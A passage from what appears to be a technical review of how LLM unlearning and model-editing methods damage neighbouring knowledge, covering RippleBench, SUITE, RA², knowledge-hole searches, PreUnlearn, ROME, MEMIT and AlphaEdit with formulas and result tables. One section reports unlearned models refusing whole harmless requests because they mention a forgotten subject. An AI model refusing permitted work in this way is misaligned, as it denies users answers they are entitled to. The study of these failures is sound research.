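$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c' :\, d(c,c') = x}\left[a_{\text{before}}(c') - a_{\text{after}}(c')\right]$$

where c′ is another topic, d is the distance between the two, and a is the model's accuracy on questions about c′. The result is a curve instead of a single retention score. Distance can be the similarity of the embeddings or an article's place in the ranking. For the seed topic "Influenza B virus", other influenza viruses fill the first ten places, rhinovirus comes between 50 and 100, and herd immunity between 250 and 500. Beyond 500 the list reaches films and database software.

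Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using versions that another team had unlearned and published. Accuracy fell most near the removed topics under all eight methods, and it recovered with distance under nearly all of them, but at different rates. It recovered smoothly with ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject. Accuracy fell a lot at every distance with GradDiff and with TAR, which is designed to resist attempts to restore the knowledge. Earlier tests of these models on MMLU had found minimal losses.

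RMU and ELM also each produced almost the same curve on the other base models the team tried, so the extent of the damage seems to depend mainly on the method. It also depended on when training stopped, because accuracy fell steadily from one checkpoint to the next under RMU but dropped early and then partly recovered under ELM.

Rinberg and colleagues found that unlearning reduced accuracy on the original WMDP questions much more than on their closest neighbours, including new questions about the same topics. They conclude that the methods suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying concepts, and that a low WMDP score can give a false impression that the model has lost a whole subject.

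That explanation can't be complete. They describe the WMDP questions as items used during training, but RMU, as Li and colleagues designed it, doesn't train on them. The two sets of questions also differ in content as well as phrasing. Experts wrote the WMDP questions to test specialist knowledge, whereas the new ones test facts from Wikipedia, which is also the source of WikiText. If these models used WikiText as retain data, the retain loss may have protected the kind of knowledge the new questions test. The gap is real, but it could reflect the retain data as much as shallow forgetting. It also looks larger when the curves use rank instead of embedding similarity, because rank exaggerates small differences among the nearest articles.

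Losses at the far end of the curve are also harder to interpret, because the same article can be near one seed topic and far from another, and the benchmark counts it at both distances. Each question appears almost eight times on average. Since the methods removed all of hazardous biology together, some of the loss recorded far from anthrax may be loss close to smallpox. Counting each article only at its smallest distance would show how much this matters. Rinberg and colleagues mention that option but chose the simpler approach.

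To check the distances against human judgement, crowd workers were asked which of two topics was closer to the seed. When one was very close and the other far away, they picked the closer one 85% to 97% of the time. When both were distant, they did no better than chance. Broad bands of distance therefore mean something to people, but the difference between rank 300 and rank 600 probably doesn't.

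The same rank can also reflect different degrees of closeness for different subjects. The four-hundredth neighbour of influenza may still concern disease, but the fiftieth neighbour of the Hadza people of Tanzania may be off topic, because Wikipedia has far fewer articles close to them. Words with several meanings also produce unrelated neighbours. The nearest article to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about an album of the same name, and the article on blood oranges ranks sixth.

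Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia's coverage is uneven and centred on the West. They used only the English edition, and the models they tested learned mainly from English text. If unlearning damages what a model knows about a disease that English Wikipedia barely covers, the curve will hardly show it. A local health worker's questions about that disease can't be assigned a distance unless Wikipedia has an article on it.

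### SUITE: sixteen tiers and two controls

Peleg and colleagues test forgetting of the *Challenger* disaster with SUITE, a collection that sorts retain questions into 16 tiers by closeness in meaning. It also includes separate questions to check whether damage spreads through similar wording or shared vocabulary.

| Kind of question | Example for the *Challenger* disaster |
|---|---|
| Closest tier | The year the shuttle *Challenger* first flew |
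| Further tiers | The shuttle *Columbia*, then other accidents and space missions |
| Same wording, different subject | How many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres |
| Same vocabulary, different subject | The depth of Challenger Deep, a trench in the Pacific |
| General knowledge | The year of Julius Caesar's assassination |

Gemini 3 Pro generated the tiers and people checked them. Half of the questions in the first 11 tiers and in the two control sets go into training. The last five tiers appear only in the test, so the test measures whether protection spreads beyond the subjects in the retain set.

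To see what this detail adds, Peleg and colleagues built a smaller corpus with only direct questions about the disaster and retain questions on related subjects. It follows the style of LKF, an earlier benchmark on lesser-known historical facts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the same methods on each corpus and tested the resulting models on SUITE. A forgotten fact counts as recoverable if the model answers any version of a question about it correctly. PDU and JensUn are two other methods that balance forgetting against retention, and JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' own.

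| Method | Retain score, older style → SUITE | Facts still recoverable, older style → SUITE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1 | 100% |
| GradDiff | 23.8 → 45.2 | 16% → 4% |
| NPO | 40.8 → 39.8 | 96% → 12% |
| PDU | 39.5 → 46.8 | 92% → 36% |
| JensUn | 45.7 → 49.1 | 12% → 0% |
| RMU | 46.9 → 49.8 | 100% → 100% |
| JensUn++ | 47.1 → 50.5 | 4% → 0% |

GradDiff regained most of its lost retain score without any change to the method. NPO also improved, because it forgot far more (last column) while its retain score fell by only a point. RMU's retain score rose, but every fact about the disaster could still be extracted, so the score mostly reflects how little RMU forgot.

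SUITE changes the forget questions, the retain questions and the amount of data at once, so the table can't show which change helped. The results also show that comparing methods on only one corpus can be misleading, since GradDiff has the worst retention by more than 15 points when trained on older-style data but beats NPO by more than 5 points when trained on SUITE.

The vocabulary questions revealed an easily missed failure. Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger", and the original model correctly answered L. After training in the older style, every method except JensUn++ produced a wrong answer or gibberish. With RMU, the model's behaviour changed whenever "Challenger" was capitalised, but not when it was in lower case. The model could similarly fail on questions about the surgeon's husband because of his surname, and questions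 about other surgeons would not reveal this.

Even with SUITE as training data, scores fell most on the nearest knowledge. In another experiment, Peleg and colleagues removed four topics from the same Llama model one after another. With GradDiff, the score fell from 44.0 to 17.3 on the closest tier and from 57.2 to 47.0 on the five unseen tiers. MMLU fell by less than one point. JensUn++ did best on the closest tier, with 38.7.

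### Whether the findings on wording and meaning conflict

Chang and Lee conclude that sentence form may matter more than subject. Rinberg and colleagues find that losses shrink as subjects become more distant, and Peleg and colleagues find the worst losses closest to the topic. Peleg and colleagues measured closeness in both form and subject on the same models, so their results for the two can be compared directly. The table gives the share of the original score that each method lost after training on the older-style corpus.

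| Method | Same subject (closest tier) | Same wording | More distant subjects (last ten tiers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 100% | 83% | 61% |
| PDU | 73% | 44% | 29% |
| NPO | 64% | 28% | 20% |
| JensUn | 100% | 33% | 9% |
| RMU | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| JensUn++ | 100% | 0% | 9% |

Every method reduced performance more on questions about the shuttle itself than on unrelated questions with the same wording. But four of the six methods reduced performance more on those unrelated questions than on questions about more distant subjects in the same field.

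This agrees with Chang and Lee's result, given what they compared. They removed everything about a person, so they had no equivalent of SUITE's closest tier. Their neighbours in subject were other people, such as a fellow writer or an actor from a film. Those neighbours resemble SUITE's more distant tiers, where wording does tend to matter more. The findings would conflict only if Chang and Lee's result meant that sharing a form with the forget set is always worse than sharing a subject.

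Shared vocabulary can't explain most of the losses on the shuttle questions, even though they also share the word "Challenger" with the forget set. On the vocabulary questions, no method lost more than 40% of its original score, and RMU lost 20%, whereas it lost its entire score on the closest tier. These percentages are rough because the question sets are small and the original model answered only 36% of the vocabulary questions correctly.

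The effect of wording also depends on the method. Chang and Lee tested four methods that train directly on the model's answers to questions. RMU instead disturbs internal activations, and shared wording barely affected it in SUITE. Same-form questions may therefore not be the best retain data for RMU, but no one has tested this.

Neighbour probes that vary only one kind of closeness can lead researchers to attribute damage to the wrong cause. Neither RWKU nor RippleBench controls for wording. If many of their close neighbours share phrases with the forget data, some of the apparent damage to a subject may come from those phrases. SUITE's controls separate the effects of subject and wording, but so far only for four topics.

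### Questions that one benchmark keeps and another removes

Even with a measure of distance, researchers must decide where to draw the boundary between knowledge to forget and knowledge to keep. Chang and Lee's example questions to forget about Rowling include which book concludes the Harry Potter series. MUSE's Books version protects what the model learned from a fan wiki, and the title of the last book is the kind of fact a fan wiki records. A model that still answers the question correctly therefore fails Chang and Lee's standard but would pass MUSE's.

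Benchmarks also differ on whether a model should forget facts about a person's career. RWKU targets whole people, so a model that forgets Steve Jobs should also forget which company he co-founded. In SUITE, the topic is only his medical history, and facts about the rest of his life belong in the closest retain tier. A blank reply about Apple would therefore raise the forgetting score in RWKU and lower the retain score in SUITE.

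The nearest neighbour of hazardous knowledge may also be something the developer wants to remove. In RippleBench, the article closest to "2001 anthrax attacks" is "Anthrax weaponization". The article on the anthrax bacterium, which vets and doctors need to know about, is only two places further down, so both are near neighbours by distance. Rinberg and colleagues expect a useful method to cause a large drop close to the target and a small one far away, but they decline to specify the shape of the curve in between. Peleg and colleagues would count a large drop in the closest tier as a failure, because their closest tier contains only knowledge worth keeping.

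Neither reading is a mistake, since one team set out to remove a cluster of related concepts and the other a short list of facts. But a drop near the target can't be counted as collateral damage until someone has decided which of the nearest topics the model should keep. For anthrax, an embedding can put the weapon and the bacterium two places apart, but that doesn't determine which of them the model should keep.

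## How losses outside the fixed tests are found

The questions in most unlearning tests are each about either something the model should forget or something it should keep, but people's questions often contain both. For example, a patient might name the surgeon who operated on her years ago and ask who runs the ward now. The developer wanted the model to keep the answer, but the question includes a name the model has learned to avoid.

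### Harmless questions that mention the removed subject

Thaker and colleagues tested such mixtures in 2024. They assumed that the person asking was not trying to trick the model, and they left out gibberish, translations, and attacks that need access to the model's parameters.

Using TOFU, they combined a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author in a single request. A model retrained without the forgotten author got the first answer wrong and the second right. The unlearned models generally treated both authors alike. A model trained to decline questions about the forgotten authors refused the whole request. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten authors, did not flag the pair, and the model answered both.

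Thaker and colleagues then scored only the part of each reply that concerned the retained author. The refusal-trained model and ECO did well when the question about that author was asked alone and much worse when it was asked in a pair, usually because they refused to answer either question. Gradient ascent scored lower from the start, but pairing hardly affected it. TOFU's ordinary questions therefore detect the weakness of gradient ascent but miss that of the other two.

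With WMDP, they replaced one randomly chosen wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the biology forget data. They dropped 265 questions that contained "NOT" or "EXCEPT", because the virus could be a correct answer to those. If anything, the swap should make a question easier, and the original Zephyr-7B did generally score higher with it. After RMU, the swap lowered accuracy by about 28 points on MMLU as a whole, to near chance, and by almost 30 points in college biology. Virology fell less, but RMU had already brought it down to chance before the swap. RMU-LAT, a variant with extra adversarial training, did worse than chance in every subject they reported.

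If a model answers a law question correctly but fails when one of the answer options mentions a virus, it still knows the law but can no longer use that knowledge in text that mentions the removed subject. RMU's retain loss does little to prevent this, because few Wikipedia passages contain a harmless question alongside the vocabulary of virology papers.

### Forget-adjacent utility

In *RA²*, Ling and colleagues turn this kind of failure into a measure. Let x be a harmless question with correct answer y, and let s be the score that model f gets for its answer. Ordinary utility is the average score:

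$$U_{\text{ret}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[s(f, x, y)\right]$$

Now let T(x; c) be the same question with some context c from the removed subject added to it. Forget-adjacent utility is

$$U_{\text{adj}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y,c,T}\left[s(f, T(x;c), y)\right]$$

The added context must not change the question, and the answer must not reveal the removed knowledge or help anyone infer it. The gap between the two scores then measures how much harmless ability the model loses when the removed subject comes up in the conversation.

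Ling and colleagues measure the gap with three changes to MMLU questions. The first replaces a wrong answer with a term from the forget data, much as Thaker and colleagues did. The second places a complete WMDP question and its answer before the MMLU question. The third adds only a short label, such as "biosecurity risk", above a question about accounting.

The table shows Zephyr-7B's accuracy in per cent. The WMDP column is the average of biology and cyber. The last row shows the paper's proposed method.

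| Model | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question | MMLU, wrong answer swapped | MMLU after a risk label | WMDP (to remove) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 55.9 | 61.1 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| KUDA | 55.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 40.6 | 28.2 |
| RMU | 56.4 | 29.4 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 27.0 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 24.6 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 30.6 |
| Retain-anchored attraction | 56.6 | 41.8 | 56.7 | 56.3 | 29.4 |

Putting a WMDP question at the start of the prompt lowered the original model's score by about 2 points and the RMU model's by 27. The result is stable: RMU averaged 29.5% over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points. KUDA did even worse, falling below chance in both of the next two columns, although it lost less than 3 points on ordinary MMLU.

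The risk-label scores are less reliable. They are all multiples of 1/64, to within rounding, so this test probably has only 64 questions. RMU would then have answered two fewer questions correctly than the original model (50.0% compared with 53.1%).

The answer swap also lowered RMU's score far less here than in the earlier experiment. RMU lost 5 points compared with its own MMLU score, or 10 compared with the original model under the same swap, while Thaker and colleagues found a loss of 28. The two tests look nearly identical and use the same base model, and *RA²* does not explain the difference. If the difference comes from how each team trained its RMU model, then the swap can affect two models very differently even when their MMLU scores are almost the same.

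Unlearning can also damage written answers. When asked which pigment makes plants green, an RMU model answered chlorophyll. But it produced a meaningless string of letters when a note above the question said that the question came from a review of biosecurity risks and needed no operational instructions.

### Moving activations towards retain text

Ling and colleagues blame the random direction in which RMU pushes activations on forget text. They argue that the activations end up in a region that the later layers can't use, so a harmless question in the same prompt suffers as well. Their method moves the activations towards ones that retain text already produces:

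1. Collect the activations of WikiText tokens at one layer and pick 5,000 that are as spread out as possible. These are the anchors.
2. For each token of forget text, find the three anchors whose directions are closest to that of its activation.
3. Train the model to turn the activation towards these three, with more weight on the closer ones.
4. Penalise changes to activations on retain text at the next layer up.

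For an activation u, the loss in the third step is

$$\sum_{j} \alpha_j \left(1 - \cos(u, r_j)\right)$$

where $r_j$ is an anchor and the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to one.

To test the explanation, they changed only the direction of the pull, so that training pushed activations away from the anchors. Accuracy on WMDP biology was almost identical (29.3% with attraction, 29.5% with repulsion), and accuracy on MMLU was slightly higher with repulsion (56.6% with attraction, 57.1% with repulsion). But when MMLU questions came after a WMDP question, accuracy was 43.0% with attraction and 24.0% with repulsion. A developer who compared only the separate WMDP and MMLU scores would have no reason to avoid the repulsion version, which loses far more accuracy when the removed subject appears in the prompt.

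The advantage over RMU is more fragile. When Ling and colleagues strengthened the pull by a third, the WMDP average fell to 28.1%, closer to RMU's 27.0%, and accuracy after a WMDP question fell to 32.6%, only about 3 points better than RMU. The advantage over RMU-LAT is much clearer, at about 20 points for the same WMDP average. On a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the ordinary MMLU score fell from 72.9% to 66.6% with attraction and to 57.3% with RMU, but attraction still lowered accuracy after a WMDP question from 73.0% to 50.6%. Ling and colleagues tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

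The anchors come from the retain set, so the choice of retain data affects both where forgotten material goes and what the loss protects. Ling and colleagues also measured accuracy on subjects close to the removed one in their test with 25 to 500 WikiText passages. The model saw the same total number of passages each time, counting repeats.

| WikiText passages | MMLU | MMLU, wrong answer swapped | MMLU after a WMDP question |
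|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 41.8 |
| 250 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 44.2 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 58.3 | 52.0 |
| 50 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 50.1 |
| 25 | 56.0 | 58.1 | 51.8 |

Accuracy after a WMDP question was 10 points higher with 25 retain passages than with 500, but this may be because the smaller sets left more of the hazardous knowledge in place. Weaker forgetting raises the same accuracy, and the paper gives no WMDP scores to check for it in these runs. All the passages came from WikiText, so the experiment varies the amount of retain data but not its subject.

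### An automated search for failures

A person still has to guess that a virus name or a hacking question might reveal a loss. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, trained a language model to find such questions. They call a question a knowledge hole if it is well formed, the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget set does not contain the answer.

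The first step was to have a language model write "adjacent questions", which are harmless questions built around keywords from the forget texts. If a forget text explains how to mix chemicals for a bomb, an adjacent question might ask about mixing ingredients for a cake. The unlearned model is not used in this step.

The search then used reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model received a starting question and wrote a new one, the unlearned model replied, and GPT-4o mini judged the result. For a question q and reply r, the main reward was

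$$J(q,r) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } q \text{ is not a valid question} \\ 10 & \text{if } q \text{ is valid and } r \text{ is gibberish} \\ c(q,r) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where c runs from 0 to 9 and is higher for worse replies. The question writer also earned bonuses for questions unlike its earlier ones, because otherwise it could collect the top reward again and again with a single successful question. A further penalty kept it from drifting too far from its original way of writing.

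Ko and colleagues saved every question that scored 10 during training, which gave 1,627 questions for RMU. GPT-4o mini removed invalid questions and any that a forget text could help answer, which left 359. Removing questions that resembled one another left 75. The same check for validity and overlap cut the adjacent questions for RMU from 1,000 to 105.

The overlap check rejected so many questions because RMU's biology forget set consists of research papers, which contain a lot of harmless biology. In an example from Ko and colleagues, a forget set defines COVID-19, so a question about that definition doesn't count as a hole, even in a harmless context. The method therefore treats everything in the forget papers as knowledge the developer meant to remove, and doesn't count the loss of harmless knowledge they contain.

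They searched for holes after applying each of four methods. RMU removed hazardous biology knowledge. The other three removed harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons, with TruthfulQA as the retain set. GPT-4o mini also scored each reply from 1 to 10, and the table gives the share of replies that scored 1, which usually means an incomplete answer or gibberish.

| Method | Adjacent questions scoring 1 | Searched questions scoring 1 | MMLU, before → after | MT-Bench, before → after |
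|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 0.535 → 0.512 | 6.70 → 5.08 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 75.2% | 89.4% | 0.535 → 0.516 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| NPO with next-word loss | 31.7% | 82.3% | 0.535 → 0.536 | 6.70 → 6.04 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 0.585 → 0.574 | 7.26 → 6.96 |

Before unlearning, no adjacent question and at most 1% of the searched questions scored 1.

The 98.7% figure represents 74 of 75 questions, all chosen because the RMU model had already failed them during the search. It shows that such questions exist and that a modest search can find them, but it doesn't measure how often users would meet one. The 45.7% figure, or 48 of 105, is closer to a failure rate because nobody chose those questions by looking at the model's replies. It still applies only to questions built from keywords in virology papers.

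The questions found by the search also differ by method. For RMU, they were mostly about viruses, vaccines and diagnosis, which fits the other evidence that its damage stays close to the target. When asked how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, the RMU model produced a jumble of words. For the other three methods, the search found questions about cooking, folklore and entertainment. The model treated with gradient ascent failed to answer how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, and the one treated with NPO failed to answer how to catch a butterfly. Those three methods had only 50 forget examples and a retain set of trick questions, which may make the damage to everyday advice less surprising.

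Some of those questions were not ideal tests, because neither the reward nor the final filter required a good answer from the original model. The original model averaged about 6 out of 10 on the questions the search found for the three methods other than RMU, compared with 7.7 on those it found for RMU.

### How the damage depends on when training stops

Ko and colleagues followed LLMU through training and found that scores on adjacent questions fell sharply as the last harmful replies were removed. After 600 steps, 4% of the model's replies to the forget questions were still harmful, and its answers to adjacent questions scored 7.0 on average, close to the original 7.3. After 740 steps, no harmful replies remained, but the adjacent score had dropped to 3.4. A developer who could accept a few harmful replies could have stopped at 600 steps and avoided nearly all of the damage on this measure.

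The search found severe failures at both points, with average scores of 1.3 and 1.1. Even after 400 steps, when more than half of the replies were still harmful, the searched questions averaged 1.7. The adjacent questions are therefore much better for estimating how much damage unlearning did, while the searched questions are much better for checking whether any damage remains undetected.

The training technique also matters. The main experiments changed only a small set of added parameters. When Ko and colleagues used LLMU to change all of the model's parameters, at a lower learning rate, the adjacent score fell from 7.3 to 5.2 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2 points across runs. About 60% of the searched questions got the lowest score. Three different judge models gave similar results, so the findings don't depend on one judge model.

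### Adding the failures to the retain data

One response is to add the discovered questions to the retain set. Ko and colleagues tried this with LLMU in two ways. In one, they trained the unlearned model further on the questions it had failed. In the other, they returned to the original model, unlearned it again with a new retain set, searched the result for new failures, and repeated the process for three rounds.

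| Model | Harmful replies | Average score on adjacent questions | Newly searched questions scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 0% | 3.5 | 89.4% |
| Further training, next-word loss | 10% | 7.5 | 65.5% |
| Further training, KL penalty | 90% | 7.2 | 15.0% |
| New retain set, round 1 | 0% | 6.1 | 87.1% |
| New retain set, round 2 | 0% | 2.4 | 94.9% |
| New retain set, round 3 | 0% | 4.7 | 91.7% |

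Further training with the KL penalty repaired most of the damage by undoing the unlearning. Training with the next-word loss instead brought back far fewer harmful replies, but a new search still found many failures.

In the repeated rounds, no harmful replies came back, and the adjacent score went up, down and up again. Ko and colleagues conclude that repairing old failures causes new ones. That may be right, but the last column is weak evidence for it, because a search that keeps only failures produces a high failure rate for any model in which it can still find some. Counting how many questions the search tried before finding each failure would better show whether failures were becoming rarer.

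In the first round, Ko and colleagues trained with 600 searched questions and 100 adjacent ones in the retain set. The share scoring below 2 fell from 39% to 12% among the adjacent questions, but only from 90% to 62% among the searched ones, so most of the searched questions still failed after training that was meant to protect them. To make room for these 700 questions, Ko and colleagues had dropped 700 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions from the retain set. They did not try either repair on RMU.

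### Questions built from patterns in the forget set

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same damage in models that handle images and text, without selecting questions by whether the model failed them. It takes the structure of a harmful answer, such as a series of steps or a phrase like "fill A with B", and asks for the same structure on a harmless topic such as cooking or gardening. It excludes any question that the forget set could help answer.

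With science questions as retain data, RMU lowered the average quality of LLaVA-1.5-7B's replies from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10. The model's scores on two standard tests of image understanding stayed the same or improved slightly, while its score on a third, VizWiz, fell from 39.6 to 31.7. The standard tests showed some of the damage, but not how large it was.

You et al. propose a repair that removes common sentence patterns from the forget loss. It identifies these patterns from the activations of a reference model trained on the retain set, and adds a loss that preserves the model's ability to produce ordinary wording. On LLaVA, quality stayed close to the original, with a score of 7.07, and the model gave no harmful replies to the test requests. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, quality also stayed close to the original, but the share of requests that got a harmful reply rose from 17% before unlearning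 to 80% afterwards. You et al. think that the method wrongly treated this model's tendency to refuse as a common pattern and excluded it from the forget loss, and that the combined losses then weakened the refusals.

### Forecasting damage before unlearning

Finding failures afterwards takes a lot of work, and Ko and colleagues end by calling for ways to predict which knowledge is at risk. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) try to predict this from the texts alone.

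They grouped WikiText passages into ten subjects and made ten forget sets of 50 passages for each subject, 100 sets in total. They ran unlearning separately on each set and measured the change at three distances: on the forget set, on other passages about the same subject, and on passages about the other nine subjects. Their main measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well.

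Gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised perplexity on average to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on the same subject and 2.4 times on other subjects. NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own predictions with the forget words made less likely, had much smaller effects, even on the forget set. For all three methods, the effect was largest on the forget set and smallest on other subjects, as it was for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B.

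Perplexity can rise without the model's answers getting worse, so Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages. They did this only for Llama with gradient ascent.

| Passages | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same subject | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other subjects | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

The model lost almost as much on other subjects as on the rest of the target's own subject. It still answered more than half of the questions about the forget set, so forgetting was weak compared with the damage elsewhere. These runs had no retain loss to limit the spread, but RippleBench also found losses at every distance with GradDiff, which does have a retain loss.

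For the forecast, Su and colleagues define damage relative to forgetting. If $R_e$ is the factor by which perplexity rises on some other set of texts, and $R_f$ the factor on the forget set, the quantity to predict is

$$\rho = \frac{\log R_e}{\log R_f}$$

A factor of 0 means no damage to the other texts, and a factor of 1 means they change as much as the target does. For gradient ascent on Llama, the average factor is 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for other subjects.

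The forecast uses 80 features of the two sets of texts, such as their length, their variety and the distance between the centres of their embeddings. It needs no gradients or unlearned model as input, but training it requires first running unlearning on other forget sets to provide examples. The distance between the centres was the strongest single predictor, and damage was lower when the sets were further apart.

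Su and colleagues trained three kinds of predictor on nine subjects, testing each on subjects left out in turn, and then tested them all on a tenth subject not used in training. A developer would have to choose a predictor by its results on the nine subjects, so the next table shows, for each case, how well the best predictor on those subjects did on the tenth. The scores are R², the share of the variation in damage that the predictor explains.

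| Model and unlearning method | Nine subjects | Tenth subject |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

These forecasts are good enough to be useful, particularly for UNDIAL. They explained only about half of the variation for gradient ascent, which did by far the most damage, and that result comes from a small test on one new subject.

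Su and colleagues recommend using the forecasts to rank risks rather than to predict exact damage, but their evidence on ranking is inconsistent. For UNDIAL, they report rank correlations (where 1 is a perfect ranking) of 0.86 to 0.90 across both models in one place, but 0.59 for Llama in another, under what they describe as the same test. They don't explain the difference, which matters to anyone deciding which subjects to check first.

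They suggest adding retain data around the subjects most at risk, but they did not test whether this reduces the damage. Xu and colleagues' adaptive sampling is some evidence that it could, since drawing nearby retain examples more often raised the retain score. Their method requires access to the model's activations, and the one-step test in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* requires a trial update. A trained PreUnlearn predictor requires only the texts.

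Su and colleagues did not test RMU, and they warn that methods that work on activations may spread damage differently. Their forecast also requires a set of texts about the knowledge at risk, so the company could learn in advance that its model might forget the surgeon's husband only if someone had thought to collect texts about him.

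## What model editing papers promise to leave unchanged

A model edit changes parameters that also produce many other answers, so researchers choose what to protect, both in the formula that changes the parameters and in the test of locality, the requirement that answers outside the edit stay the same. Editing still looks easier to contain than unlearning, because an edit changes one fact and the editor knows what the new answer should be.

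### Writing one fact into a layer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, which edits a fact by changing one matrix, W, in one layer. They treat the layer as a lookup table. When the model processes a subject's name, the activations that reach W act as a key k, and the product Wk is a value that carries the model's information about the subject.

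One of their test edits moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Let k\* be the key for the university and v\* a value that makes the model answer "Glasgow". ROME looks for the change Δ that stores the new value while disturbing existing knowledge as little as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert \Delta K \rVert^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad (W+\Delta)\,k_* = v_*$$

The columns of K are the keys of everything the layer already stores. (Meng and colleagues write the first part as the error on the stored values. They assume W already fits those values as well as it can, which makes the two versions equivalent.)

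The penalty depends on K only through the covariance matrix $C = KK^\top$. With a Lagrange multiplier Λ for the condition, setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, so $\Delta = \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. Putting this back into the condition fixes Λ, and the update is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

At any other key k, the value then changes by

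$$\Delta k = (v_* - Wk_*)\cdot\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The fraction is the share of the edit that spills over. It is the overlap ratio from the linear model of unlearning, except that C⁻¹ gives less weight to overlap in directions that existing keys use heavily.

For example, suppose keys have two features and C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. The new fact has the key (1,1). An old fact with the key (1,0) changes by 10% of the edit, and one with the key (0,1) changes by 90%. If both features had been equally common, each old fact would have changed by 50%. So the formula shifts the change from common knowledge to rare knowledge, and the text used to compute C determines which knowledge counts as common.

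### Wikipedia as the retain set

MEMIT, the successor to ROME, writes thousands of facts at once across several layers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, no longer require every new fact to fit exactly. For each layer they minimise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{k}\lVert \Delta k\rVert^2 + \sum_{i}\lVert (W+\Delta)k_i - v_i\rVert^2$$

where the average runs over existing keys and the sum over new facts. The solution is

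$$\Delta = R K_1^\top\left(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top] + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

Here K₁ contains the new keys, and R contains the differences between the new and current values. λ, typically 15,000, sets the weight on preserving existing behavior, as α does in unlearning.

Nobody has a list of the keys a model stored during pretraining, so the MEMIT paper assumes that a random sample of inputs can represent them. For ROME, the team ran random Wikipedia articles through the model and recorded the key at every token, not only at subject names. This sample is the retain set, although the papers present it as a statistic computed before editing.

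Words like "the" must contribute far more keys to this sample than any one person or place, and a subject that Wikipedia barely covers contributes almost nothing. The matrix stores only totals, so it doesn't protect any individual fact. An edit could change directions that matter mainly for the surgeon's small hospital with little penalty.

The papers give different sample sizes. The ROME paper reports 100,000 key vectors. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, put the MEMIT sample at about 44 million vectors per layer, which took 36 hours to compute for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. If the "100,000 samples" in later papers are passages, 44 million vectors works out to about 440 tokens per passage, so both figures could describe the same procedure. *AnyEdit++* (2026) still uses 100,000 Wikipedia samples and a weight of 15,000 to limit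 interference with "general knowledge".

ROME also has a safeguard for the edited subject itself. While it searches for v\*, it penalises changes in how the model continues a phrase such as "Gazi University is a", which serves as a proxy for all the other facts the model has stored about the university. The safeguard is meant to prevent errors like the one that followed when constrained fine-tuning changed Liberty Island's location to Scotland in GPT-2 XL, and the model then described the island as if it were a university campus.

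### AlphaEdit's guarantee

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, drop the penalty on existing keys and use null-space projection, as several unlearning methods do, with the Wikipedia sample as the knowledge to keep. A projection P confines each edit to directions that the sampled keys hardly use, so that

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

where K₀ holds the sampled keys. A further term protects earlier edits when new ones follow.

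The equation is only approximate, because AlphaEdit also uses a threshold and treats a direction as free if its eigenvalue in the covariance matrix is 0.01 or less. Fang and colleagues describe K₀ as 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, each with a subject, a relation and an object. They cite the MEMIT paper for this, but MEMIT samples the layer's inputs in general. "Preserved knowledge" in their proof means this sample, and the proof doesn't apply to a fact whose key points in a direction the sample doesn't cover.

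### Random questions and shared answers

Most locality tests come from two datasets. In zsRE, each edit comes with one question drawn at random from the rest of the dataset. For example, one record gives the year the army commissioned the Panzer 58 tank, and its locality question is when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended.

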